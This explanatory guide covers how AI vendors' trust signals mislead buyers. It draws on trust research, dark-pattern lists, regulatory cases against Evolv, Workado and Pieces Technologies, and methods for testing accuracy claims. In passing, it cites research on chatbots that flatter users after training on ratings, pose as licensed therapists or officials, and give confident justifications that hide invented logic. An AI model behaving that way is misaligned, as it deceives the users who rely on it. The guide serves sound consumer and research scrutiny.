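# False trust signals from AI vendors and how to check them

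## How trust signals work and how they mislead

A trust signal is anything an AI vendor, the company that develops or sells a system, shows that can affect how far people trust that system. Examples include accuracy figures, citations under a chatbot's answer, a display of its reasoning, a friendly manner, a certificate on the company's website and a published safety policy. Researchers who study how people use computers call these trustworthiness cues. Buyers and users rely on them because they can seldom examine the system itself, and few could understand its inner workings if they did.

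Some signals mislead because they are false, as when a vendor quotes a score its system never reached. Others are true but still mislead, because they are unrelated to the system's quality or because people take them for stronger evidence than they are. Telling these cases apart requires a few ideas about trust, the oldest of which come from research on managers and employees.

### What trust can rest on

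Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party. Trust therefore requires risk, and someone who recalculates every figure an AI assistant produces risks very little and hardly trusts it.

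They trace most of a party's trustworthiness to three characteristics. Ability is the set of skills that lets the party get results in a particular domain. It does not carry over to other domains, so an excellent analyst may be hopeless with an important customer. Benevolence is how much the party seems to want what is good for the person trusting it, for reasons other than its own profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable, so a company that consistently pursues profit at any cost may still lack it.

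Someone can have one of these characteristics without the others. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee considering a possible mentor. A capable and upright manager with no attachment to the employee might use a confessed mistake in whatever way helps the company most. A kind manager who does not know how the organisation works could damage the employee's career. The same goes for software. A chatbot's warm manner is at most a sign of benevolence, so users can't infer from it that the answers are right. Nor does a high test score show whose interests the product serves.

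The 1995 scheme has to be adapted for software, which has no wishes of its own. In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray, who studied how operators come to trust automatic machinery, proposed that this trust rests on performance, process and purpose. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, matched these with the scheme's three parts. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably, and corresponds to ability. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the task, and corresponds to integrity. Purpose is why its designers built it, and corresponds to benevolence. Judging benevolence therefore means judging the people behind the machine. A commercial vendor always has a profit motive, so evidence of benevolence has to come from what the product and the company do when the user's interest conflicts with the company's revenue.

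### From the model to the user's judgement

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, trace how an AI model's properties affect what people believe about it. Their account is called MATCH, for model, affordances, trustworthiness cues and heuristics. They illustrate it with an imaginary app, HealthChecker, which suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms. Its users include Eric, a patient with no expertise in medicine or AI, and Jessie, a primary care doctor who knows a little about AI.

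The chain starts with the model's properties. Ability covers how accurate the model is, whether it works equally well for different groups of people, and how well it handles unfamiliar data. Benevolence covers what its creators meant it for, including whether they meant it to protect privacy. Integrity covers whether it reaches its diagnoses by sound steps. An accuracy figure is only an estimate of one of these properties, calculated on a particular set of test cases.

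Users can learn about those properties only through certain parts of the system, which Liao and Sundar call affordances. The term comes from psychology, where it means the features of a thing that suggest what one can do with it. The first kind is the output, which here is the suggested diagnosis. The second is transparency, which covers performance figures, explanations, documentation, and reports of audits or reviews. The third is interaction, which covers the look of the app, the choice of a chatbot over a form, the settings users can change, and the ratings other people have left.

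Each part carries signals, which people read in two ways. They may examine the content and reason about it, which psychologists call systematic processing, or apply a rule of thumb, which is called heuristic processing. Such rules include the beliefs that machines make fewer mistakes than people, that an official seal means somebody competent has checked, and that a system that can explain itself must be good at its job. People use these rules when they lack the knowledge or motivation to examine the content. Jessie can compare HealthChecker's diagnosis with her own, but Eric cannot, so he may believe it because a computer produced it or because it agrees with what he already suspected.

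MATCH covers trust in the model and deliberately leaves out trust in the company. That is a gap for purchasers, since a good model can come from a company that breaks its promises about data. Purchasers can ask the same chain of questions about the company's conduct instead of the model's properties.

### Three conditions for a warranted signal

Liao and Sundar call a signal warranted when it meets three conditions. One is truthfulness, which requires the vendor to use the signal without meaning to deceive. HealthChecker would fail this condition if it displayed a badge for review board approval when no board had reviewed the app.

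A trust signal is relevant only if it reflects some property of the model. HealthChecker's sleek design and chatbot format raise Eric's trust considerably without anyone lying to him, but neither has anything to do with the quality of the diagnoses. Vendors cannot avoid such signals altogether, because every app needs some design and format, but they can make them less prominent or remind new users that they mean little.

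A calibrated signal leads its intended users to trust the property about as much as the property deserves. Suppose the app correctly lists the symptoms that weighed most in a diagnosis. Jessie can judge whether those were the right symptoms to weigh. If Eric trusts the diagnosis more just because it comes with an explanation, the signal is truthful and relevant but not calibrated for him. The same signal can therefore be warranted for one audience and unwarranted for another, so a vendor's evidence that doctors read it correctly doesn't show that patients do.

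Truthfulness is hard for an outsider to judge because it depends on the vendor's intent, which outsiders rarely see. A figure that a vendor miscopied in good faith may do as much damage as one it invented. Liao and Sundar recommend that the industry favour signals that an undeserving vendor would struggle to produce. It is often easier for a buyer to start with relevance and calibration, which can fail whatever the vendor intended and which the buyer can test without knowing that intent.

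### Actual and perceived trustworthiness

Calibration compares a system's actual trustworthiness with its perceived trustworthiness. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two in its Trustworthiness Assessment Model. Actual trustworthiness is how well the system meets a person's standards for a given task at a given time, and perceived trustworthiness is how well that person thinks it does. People can't observe actual trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from signals, much as they guess from someone's clothes and talkativeness that they are outgoing.

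Actual trustworthiness depends on a person's standards and circumstances, so one system can deserve different amounts of trust from different people. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a skin cancer classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin, and two patients who both require 90 per cent. The system meets that standard for the light-skinned patient but not for the dark-skinned one. To extend the example, if four-fifths of the test images came from light-skinned people, overall accuracy would be 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92 per cent. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, and the dark-skinned patient would wrongly conclude from it that the system met their standard.

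An accurate judgement, on this model, needs four things. Two of them lie on the system's side:

- Relevant signals, meaning ones that vary with actual trustworthiness. Results on the task itself qualify. A popular brand is a weak signal, and a human-like manner may be no signal at all, since a vendor can give one to any system, good or bad.
- Available signals. The quality of the training data may matter a great deal, but users cannot weigh it if the vendor publishes nothing about it.

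The other two depend on the user, who has to notice the signal and use it well. People may miss a description of the training data if it sits behind a faint link. Studies that Schlicker and colleagues review suggest that lay people give more weight to a few of their own experiences with a system than to large-scale tests, and that an early error reduces trust more than the same error later. A demonstration that happens to go well can therefore outweigh a good deal of published evidence.

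Many signals also reach people second-hand. A developer tests a system and summarises the result; a certifier reads the summary and issues a label; a manager sees the label and recommends the product. Each of them can lose or distort information. The developer may report accuracy but no other measure of error. Someone may also lie, and Schlicker and colleagues give the example of the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

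A label can change how trustworthy an AI product seems even when the product does not exist. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people made-up smart fridges and voice assistants from invented brands, some with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. Better labels raised people's trust, their intention to use the product and the price they thought it was worth, but not their opinion of the brand. People rated products without a label about the same as products with a middling one, so missing information did not make them wary. The participants had little besides the label to judge by, so the effect is probably weaker for products people have used for months.

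People can trust an AI system too much or too little. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) distinguish overtrust, relying on a system when it is wrong, from disuse, ignoring it when it is right. They point out that general suspicion does not solve the problem of overtrust, because it also makes people reject correct answers. Users need a way to recognise when they should not rely on the system.

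### Changing the system to see whether trust follows

A person can trust a good system for a bad reason. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines warranted trust by its cause. It treats trust as a belief that the system will keep to a particular contract, such as "gives correct answers" or "does not discriminate by race". That trust is warranted if it results from the system's capacity to keep the contract, so changing the capacity should change the trust.

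One way to test whether trust depends on a system's quality is to measure how much people trust it, change its real quality, and measure trust again. Suppose people who have used a diagnostic assistant for a week rate their trust at 7 out of 10. The tester then replaces the model with one that is wrong far more often, keeps every screen the same, and gives it to a similar group for a week. If they also rate their trust at 7, the trust came from something other than the quality of the diagnoses. If their rating is 3, much of the first group's trust was warranted. The tester could also improve the model and check whether trust rises.

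Jacovi and colleagues use a polished interface as their example. Polished products may well have better models on average, because a large budget pays for both. If so, polish is reasonable statistical evidence of a good model, as long as vendors of poor models cannot afford it. But trust that rests on polish will not fall when the model gets worse, so on this definition it is unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent.

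The test costs money, its results may not hold for other groups of users, and a buyer usually cannot degrade a vendor's model, though an organisation can often put two models of known, different quality behind the same interface. The task must also carry some risk, because asking people whether they trust a system on a question with nothing at stake measures neither their trust nor the system's trustworthiness.

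Liao and Sundar apply the same idea to single signals. Anyone can use a simple version of it by asking what would happen to the signal if the system got worse. An accuracy figure that the vendor recalculates each month would fall, but the friendly tone and a figure printed on a brochure two years ago would stay the same.

### When a signal is a dark pattern

Some misleading trust signals are dark patterns, interface designs that trick or push people into choices or beliefs against their own interests. Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010, and *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022) quotes his definition of them as tricks in websites and apps that make people do things they did not mean to do, such as buying something or signing up. *Mapping the Landscape of Dark Patterns Scholarship* (Gray, Sánchez Chamorro and colleagues, 2023), a review of 79 publications, describes them as deceptive, manipulative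 or coercive tactics that lead users to decisions against their own interest.

False trust signals work by changing what people believe, as deceptive dark patterns do. *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (2021) separates designs that alter the available choices from designs that manipulate information by deceiving people or hiding things from them. Mathur and colleagues, quoted in the law article *A Juridicidade e a Regulamentação dos Dark Patterns* (2023), describe deceptive dark patterns as ones that "induce false beliefs in users" through false statements, misleading statements or omissions. For example, a false notice that twelve people are looking at the same hotel room can lead a shopper to book by making demand seem higher. A false mark of verification beside a chatbot's answer can likewise lead a reader to act on the answer by making it seem more reliable.

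Most of the research, however, concerns purchases and consent. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) reports a crawl of about 11,000 shopping websites, *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (2024) examines how sites handle Californians' right to opt out under the state's privacy law, and *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) studies cookie banners. They show that such designs are common, but not how strongly a badge or a confident tone affects trust in an AI system. Measuring that effect requires experiments on trust itself.

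Researchers also disagree about whether a dark pattern has to be intentional. *DECEPTICON* (2025) makes the intention to deceive or manipulate central to its definition, and requires the deception or manipulation to occur in the interface or the user's experience of it. In *A systematic literature review on dark patterns for the legal community*, Isola and Esposito (2025) reviewed 77 articles and concluded that the definition should not include intent, because several recognised types of dark pattern do not require it. They define dark patterns as design choices that distort users' behaviour. If a team added an explanation panel in good faith and it made patients accept wrong diagnoses, the panel would be a dark pattern under Isola and Esposito's definition but not under *DECEPTICON*'s. Isola and Esposito's definition is easier to apply from outside a company, since an investigator can measure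 a design's effect on people without having to prove what the designers intended.

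## Listing a vendor's signals and stating what each one claims

A check starts with a list of the vendor's trust signals. Most appear in the product, on the website, in sales material (including what a salesperson says during a demonstration) or in documents such as contracts, test reports and system cards. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, limits and risks. Signals in the product are the easiest to overlook, because few people think of a green tick or a polite tone as a claim about quality.

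Each entry needs a dated copy of the vendor's wording, because vendors change it and a buyer without a copy may struggle to prove what it said. Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells AI weapons scanners to schools and large venues. In a press release of 20 February, it named the UK government's National Protective Security Authority among several testers that had found its Express scanner "highly effective" at detecting firearms and many other weapons. The BBC learned that the authority does no such testing. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that Evolv then reworded the release to say that an independent British company had "tested and validated" the scanner using the authority's standards. That company, Metrix NDT, had run tests but told the BBC it was "not correct" to say it had validated the system.

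A useful record of a signal includes a screenshot or saved file, the date, the source and the product version shown. When a salesperson makes a claim aloud, the buyer can repeat it in an email and ask for confirmation.

Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, use Simone Natale's term "banal deception" for misleading effects that come from a system's ordinary friendliness and ease of use. Typing dots, for example, make software look like a person composing a reply. Because these effects build up through routine use and no single screen contains a trick, the paper calls for audits that follow interactions over time. A buyer testing a chatbot should therefore save whole conversations from several weeks.

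### Writing a sentence that could be false

The buyer then rewrites each signal as a sentence that evidence could disprove. Evolv's claim that its scanners detect all weapons needs no rewriting, because one missed knife would disprove it. Most signals need more detail, so "95% accurate" has to become something like "version 4 gave the right diagnosis for 95 of every 100 adult patients in a 2026 test". The buyer asks the vendor for any details that are missing.

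Some phrases can't be rewritten as testable claims. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, studies AI washing, the practice of exaggerating or inventing a product's AI capabilities. One form is using words such as "intelligent", "smart" or "deep learning" with no technical detail. No test result could contradict "smart scheduling", for example. If the vendor can't say what it means either, the buyer can cross it off the list.

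A design feature makes no explicit claim, so the buyer has to write down what it leads users to expect. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) is a useful model because it defines many dark patterns by what the user expects and what they get instead. A tick beside an answer, for example, might lead users to expect that somebody checked it. Users may read the same tick differently, so it helps to ask a few of the people who will use the tool what they think it means and to list each reading as a separate claim.

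The buyer can then send the sentences to the vendor and ask it to confirm or correct each one in writing. The vendor might correct "Detects all weapons" to "detects most firearms and some large knives", which would be much more informative to a venue. Evolv told the BBC that it had informed venues of all its scanners' "capabilities and limitations", so its customers may have had a more accurate account than the public.

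### How signals mislead

Some signals are simply false, as Evolv's claim about all weapons seems to be. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that documents shared by the research firm IPVM suggest the scanners may miss certain types of knives and some bombs. After a 2022 stabbing at a school in Utica, New York, that used the technology, critics had also accused the company of overstating what it could do.

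Other claims have too little evidence or none. Metrix had evidence of some tests, but the word "validated" implied more. Elsayed gives the example of a company that publishes a pledge of ethical AI but has no policy, board or audits to carry it out. The company may be sincere, but a buyer has no reason to rely on the pledge.

A vendor can also present a fact about the company as if it were a fact about the model. When Evolv publicised a test result in 2022, it said the result confirmed what hundreds of customers and more than 200 million visitors already knew from "personal experience". The numbers may well be right, but they measure sales and footfall. A visitor who walks through a scanner without a weapon doesn't learn whether it would have caught one.

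The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security ran the test and gave the Express scanner 2.84 out of 3.00 in March 2022. Evolv described the centre as a "fully independent third party". IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* reports that Evolv had paid for the test without disclosing it, and had also given the centre tens of thousands of dollars in sponsorship. This is borrowed authority, in which a vendor uses another party's reputation to support more than that party vouches for. Payment alone doesn't make a result wrong, but readers would probably have given the score less weight if they had known Evolv paid for it.

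IPVM also alleges that the centre hid the true results. Even an accurate average can hide a low score on an important feature. If a test marked ten features out of 3, nine scores of 3 and one of 1.4 would average 2.84, and the 1.4 could be for finding knives. A vendor that quotes only the average, or only its best test, is showing a selected result.

Results also go out of date. If the company has changed the scanner's software or sensitivity settings since 2022, the 2022 score is still true of the old version but outdated as a description of the new one.

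Finally, a design feature can imply a quality without asserting it. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a case study in which people put unwarranted faith in numbers that an AI system showed them without explanation. Similarly, *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that trust in chatbots often depends on humanlike presentation, apparent authority and fluent language rather than accuracy. Vendors may not think of these features as signals. According to *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026), designers often see humanlikeness as a "nice to have" and don't acknowledge its effect on users.

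### What the published lists catch and miss

Researchers have published several lists of deceptive designs and claims that can remind a buyer what to look for. The broadest, an ontology by Gray and colleagues, merges ten existing lists, half of them from regulators, into 64 types of dark pattern under five strategies: sneaking, obstruction, interface interference, forced action and social engineering. Several types fit AI products well. "Endorsements and Testimonials" covers recommendations whose source is biased, misleading, incomplete or false. "Hidden Information" covers relevant facts that a company disguises or presents as irrelevant, such as a known weakness. "Cuteness" covers attractive features that may lead someone to trust a robot too much.

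Much of the material behind the ontology concerns shopping, privacy and social media, which limits its use. It has no type for an inflated accuracy figure or for a certificate that covers something other than the product. Gray and colleagues expect others to extend it, and show how by adding patterns that other researchers found in Japanese apps.

*Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) applies five strategies from an older list to the explanations that AI systems give. Four of the five are also in the ontology. A company could bury its real reasons in pages of technical language. It could say that a recommendation is "based on factors such as" two harmless ones and leave out a sensitive one, such as the user's relationship status. A shop could refuse to explain a recommendation until the customer had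 placed an order. The paper presents these as possibilities and doesn't show how often companies do them. Chromik and colleagues also admit that some of the patterns are hard to avoid. A model may use hundreds of inputs, so a full list overwhelms the reader and a short one gives a distorted picture.

Most of their examples concern explanations that are hard to reach or that serve another purpose, such as advertising. But an explanation can be easy to find, readable and faithful to the model and still falsely reassure people. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) describes a heat map that shows which parts of a cancer scan most affected an AI system's diagnosis. If the map highlights the hospital's name printed on the image, it accurately describes a faulty model. A doctor who looked closely would see the fault, but most patients probably would not.

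The most useful list for chatbots is in *The Siren Song of LLMs* by Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026). It has 11 types of dark pattern that occur in conversations with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind most chatbots. Shi and colleagues drafted the list from earlier work, including the benchmark DarkBench, then added six types after comparing it with 482 reported incidents from two public databases. One of the six, "Simulated Authority", covers chatbots that presented themselves as licensed therapists, tax advisers or government officials. Another type, "Opaque Reasoning Processes", covers confident justifications that hide flawed or invented logic.

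The list covers only signals within the conversation, so it leaves out the vendor's website, test scores and certificates, which also need checking. Shi and colleagues say it is not exhaustive, and they compiled it mainly to supply scenarios for a study of users.

Elsayed's typology covers the company's side and divides AI washing into four types:

- Marketing and branding, such as selling a product as "AI-powered" when it contains little or no AI.
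- Technical capability inflation, which usually relies on a partial truth. A company might advertise a service as fully autonomous with "99% accuracy" when people do part of the work.
- Strategic signalling, where a company announces partnerships or research projects mainly for how they look.
- Governance and ethical washing, where it publishes principles without any process to enforce them. Elsayed considers this the most harmful type, because it exploits people's ethical concerns and does little about the risks.

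This typology leaves out the product's own behaviour, including its tone and layout. It is also based on an analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are, so it gives little information about how common each type is. Strunk, Nissen and colleagues (2026) instead started from regulatory documents and media reports in *Towards Conceptualizing AI Washing*, which describes AI washing as a self-reinforcing process.

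None of the four lists has a category for claims that used to be true, so a buyer using them should add columns for each signal's date and the version it refers to.

### Whether intent matters

The lists differ on whether a dark pattern must be intentional, as general definitions of the term do. Chromik and colleagues count only purposeful deception as a dark pattern. Baroni, Puska and Pereira (2026), in *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon*, likewise use intention to separate deceptive patterns from "anti-patterns", bad designs that result from ignorance or inexperience. Gray and colleagues use "dark pattern" whatever the designer intended. Shi and colleagues take no position on developers' motives, because it is often unclear whether anyone chose the behaviour. For example, developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which can produce exaggerated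 flattery that nobody intended.

Ehsan and Riedl use "explainability pitfalls" for harmful effects of AI explanations that occur even when nobody means to manipulate users, and reserve "dark patterns" for deliberate deception. The distinction is fair, because a team that didn't foresee how people would read its numbers needs better testing, and accusing it of fraud would be unjust and unhelpful. But the numbers mislead the hospital that bought the system either way.

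In the list, a buyer can record the effect and leave the motive blank. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) proposes a test that doesn't require knowing the motive. A design is dark if it lacks the function people expect from that kind of feature and the difference benefits the owner at the user's expense. Readers expect a citation, for example, to lead to a passage that supports the statement. If a chatbot's links open respectable websites that contain no such passage, the function is missing, and the vendor benefits because its answers look better researched than they are.

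Motive matters again once the buyer has found a problem. A company that lied about one test may have lied about others, so a lie makes every claim the buyer can't check less believable. An honest mistake casts much less doubt on those claims. Some legal remedies also depend on intent. The buyer can learn something about motive by reporting the problem in writing. A vendor that fixes it promptly probably acted in good faith. A vendor that still shows the same unexplained numbers a year later can no longer say it didn't know they could mislead buyers.

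### A worked example

Suppose a hospital is considering WardBrief, an invented tool that summarises a patient's notes for the doctor taking over their care. The buying team finds eight signals.

| Signal | Claim, as a sentence that could be false | Dimension | Property that would make it true | Cheapest useful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "98% accurate", in a 2024 brochure | Of every 100 summaries by the current version, 98 have no wrong or missing facts | Ability | A low error rate on notes like this hospital's | Have two doctors compare 30 summaries with the full notes |
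| A link from each sentence to the notes | The linked passage supports the sentence | Integrity | The tool draws its statements from the record | Open 20 links and read the passages |
| A green "verified" tick | Something checked this summary against the notes and could have rejected it | Integrity | A separate check that withholds the tick when it finds a fault | Summarise ten test records that contradict themselves and see whether the tick ever disappears |
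| "I've carefully read all 214 pages" | The tool used the whole record | Ability | It processes every page, however long the record | Put an invented allergy on the last page of a long test record |
| Logos of 40 hospitals | Doctors at 40 hospitals use the tool in routine care | Ability | Continued use by people who have seen its mistakes | Phone two of the hospitals, chosen by the buyer |
| An information-security certificate | An outside auditor examined how the company protects data in this product | Integrity | Sound security practices that cover this product | Read the certificate's scope and expiry date |
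| "We never train on your data" | Neither the vendor nor its suppliers use patients' notes to train models | Benevolence | A decision to forgo the data that also binds suppliers | Look for the same promise in the contract |
| "Founded by doctors" | Doctors at the company can stop a release that would endanger patients | Benevolence | Clinical staff with power over commercial decisions | Ask for an example of a release they delayed |

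The claim in the last row goes well beyond the vendor's words. "Founded by doctors" reassures hospitals because it suggests that the company puts patients first, so that is the claim to check. The phrase can be true even if the founders no longer have any say over releases.

Checking 30 summaries can disprove the accuracy figure but can't confirm it. If 98 per cent of summaries were free of errors, the doctors would find four or more faulty ones among 30 only about three times in a thousand. But a tool that got only 95 per cent right would still produce 30 clean summaries about one time in five, since 0.95 to the power of 30 is about 0.21.

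The checks can also find different errors. Suppose WardBrief leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. Every link in the summary could still lead to a passage that supports the linked sentence, because the links cover only what the tool included. The green tick might also appear, if the tool's own check looks only at the sentences in the summary. To find the omission, the doctors would have to start from the full notes and look for each important fact in the summary. That takes longer than opening links, but such an omission could kill a patient, so the hospital should do it before relying on either the links or the tick.

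## Testing claims of accuracy and capability

Checking 30 summaries could show that WardBrief's 98 per cent figure was wrong, but to find the true figure the hospital would need a larger test, on cases the vendor had not chosen. The same method works for most AI products, and staff who know the job can usually use it themselves.

### A test in five steps

A hypothetical insurer wants a tool to send each customer's letter to the right department out of six. The vendor claims 98 per cent accuracy.

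1. Define the task and the population. The insurer writes down what one case is (a letter), what counts as right (the department that ought to handle it) and which letters the figure has to cover. Here that means every letter from the past three months, including handwritten ones and letters that raise two complaints at once.
2. Ask for the vendor's test data and method. The insurer needs to know how many cases the vendor tested, where they came from, who decided the right answers, which version of the tool took the test and whether any of the cases had also been in its training data. It should also ask what other tests the vendor ran. Customers' privacy may be a good reason to keep the cases themselves secret, but it doesn't explain a refusal to give their number or source.
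3. Draw a fresh sample from the buyer's own cases. The insurer numbers the letters and lets a computer pick 300 at random, because staff who pick "typical" letters tend to leave out the awkward ones. It fixes the sample size and the pass mark beforehand, so that nobody can stop the test at a flattering moment.
4. Score the answers blind. Two experienced clerks each choose a department for every letter without seeing the tool's choice, since it is easy to agree with a plausible answer on the screen. A third clerk settles disagreements. If the first two agree on only 90 per cent of letters, a claim of 98 per cent makes little sense for this task.
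5. Report a range as well as a single figure.

Suppose the tool matches the clerks on 240 of the 300 letters, or 80 per cent. A different random 300 would have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures that variation, and here it is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 300, or about 2.3 percentage points. About 95 per cent of samples fall within two standard errors of the true figure, so the tool's accuracy on all the letters is probably between about 75 and 85 per cent. This result rules out an accuracy of 98 per cent, at which the tool would have made about 6 mistakes in 300 letters instead of 60.

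With 100 letters the range would be about 8 points either side, and with 1,200 a little over 2. Halving the range takes four times as many cases. The range accounts only for chance in which letters were picked, not for mistakes the clerks made or handwritten letters that someone left out.

The insurer has to decide based on its own letters, even if the vendor says they are unusual. Perhaps they are, and the 98 per cent figure may be accurate for another company's post.

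### Workado's 98 per cent

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that it said could tell with 98.3 per cent accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, accused it of making that claim without adequate evidence. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, gives the fullest account.

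Users pasted in text, and the tool coloured each sentence red if it was likely to be machine-written and green if it was not. The company aimed it mainly at marketers, advertisers, students and other writers, and for about a year charged $49 a month for unlimited use. It advertised that the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays, and that it worked on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

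Workado hadn't built its detection model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, and had put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, they report 98.2 per cent accuracy on such abstracts and label the result "in-domain", meaning that they tested the model on the same kind of text they had trained it on. Workado ran no tests of its own on marketing copy or other everyday writing.

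The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. Its best overall accuracy there was 74.5 per cent, and it caught only 53.2 per cent of the machine-written texts. When the FTC announced the case, it gave 53 per cent as the accuracy on "general-purpose content", and an official compared the detector to a coin toss. That is a little unfair, because 53.2 per cent is only the share of machine-written texts that it caught. If the test had equal numbers of each kind, and both figures came from the same run, the model must have been right about nearly 96 per cent of the human-written texts, compared with half for a coin toss. The case against Workado holds either way, since 74.5 per cent is far below 98.3.

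Detectors commonly fail this way. Kampouridis (2026), in *Out-of-distribution detection of machine generated text*, notes that they often perform worse when the topic or type of text changes, when the text comes from an unfamiliar generator, or when someone has paraphrased it. Workado's customers faced at least two of those changes.

The FTC approved its final order against Workado 3–0 in August 2025. The company may make claims about how well its detectors work only if they aren't misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC's notice explaining the terms, requires evidence sufficient "in quantity, quality, and timeliness" and applies the rule to image and video detectors as well as text detectors. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company must have that evidence each time it repeats a claim, so it can't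 rely on an old test indefinitely.

Workado must also keep its evidence, describe it on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send the FTC compliance reports for four years. The order generally lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. The law firm Crowell pointed out in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the settlement itself cost Workado nothing. Crowell added that the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing, but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

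Few vendors are under an order like this, though American sellers must still have evidence for an objective claim before they make it. A buyer can ask any vendor for the same kind of description. In Workado's case, the name of the students' model, "roberta-academic-detector", would have been enough to raise the question.

### When many of the flags are wrong

Even a detector that is right 98 per cent of the time can produce many false accusations if most texts are human-written. Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, of which 500 are machine-written, and the detector correctly classifies 98 per cent of each kind. It flags 490 of the machine-written essays, but also 190 of the 9,500 human-written ones. About 28 per cent of the 680 flagged essays are therefore human-written, and their authors are wrongly accused.

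| Detector | Machine-written essays flagged (of 500) | Human essays wrongly flagged (of 9,500) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 98% of both kinds | 490 | 190 | 72% |
| Catches 53% of machine text, right on 96% of human text | 266 | 399 | 40% |
| Right on 53% of both kinds | 265 | 4,465 | under 6% |

The middle row is the estimate for Workado's model on everyday text, and the bottom row is what the FTC's "53 percent" would mean if it applied to both kinds of text.

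The base rate is the share of essays that are machine-written. If it were a half instead of a twentieth, the 98 per cent detector's flags would be right 98 per cent of the time. A vendor that tests on equal numbers of human-written and machine-written essays will therefore find that a much higher share of flags are correct than a university that gets few machine-written essays.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common. On research abstracts, the students' page on Hugging Face gives the model a precision of 96.8 per cent (the share of its flags that were right) and a recall of 99.7 per cent (the share of machine-written abstracts it caught). With equal numbers of each kind, those figures imply that it missed only 0.3 per cent of machine-written abstracts but flagged 3.3 per cent of human ones. Nearly all its mistakes were false accusations, even on the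 text it was trained for. At that rate, it would wrongly flag more than 300 of 9,500 honest essays. So the university should ask for the two error rates separately and estimate the base rate itself.

### Claims of almost no errors

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to the press release in which the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company in September 2024. A hallucination is something the AI makes up. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces patients' data in real time, according to the same press release. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* also mentions a "critical hallucination rate" of less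 than 0.001 per cent, which is the same number.

The attorney general's investigators concluded that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The press release does not include an error rate from the investigators to compare with the company's. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and ensure that hospital staff understand how much to rely on them.

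If a tool makes a severe error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*, so *n* cases without a severe error support a claim that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000 cases, the vendor needs about 300,000 independent cases with no severe errors.

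Checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take one clinician 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. If reviewers notice only half of the severe errors, the test needs twice as many clean summaries, or 600,000. A vendor might use a second AI model as the checker, but then the result depends on how many errors that model can find.

A hospital can't confirm a severe error rate as low as the advertised limit of 1 in 100,000 summaries, but it may be able to disprove it. If the claim were true, the chance of finding even one severe error in 1,000 summaries would be about 1 per cent, so finding one is strong evidence against the claim. Finding none shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the advertised limit.

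The hospital should also ask what unit the error rate uses. If the rate is 1 severe error per 100,000 sentences and a typical summary has 20 sentences, there is one severe error in every 5,000 summaries.

### How benchmark scores mislead

Many vendors quote scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, instead of results from customers' own work. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but a vendor can raise its score without improving the product.

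The easiest way for a vendor to exaggerate a model's capability is to report results selectively. It can run 20 benchmarks and publish the best five, or train several versions and report only the top score, without publishing a false number. A buyer can ask for every result and compare the published benchmarks with those the vendor reported for its previous model. If a benchmark is missing, the new model may have done badly on it.

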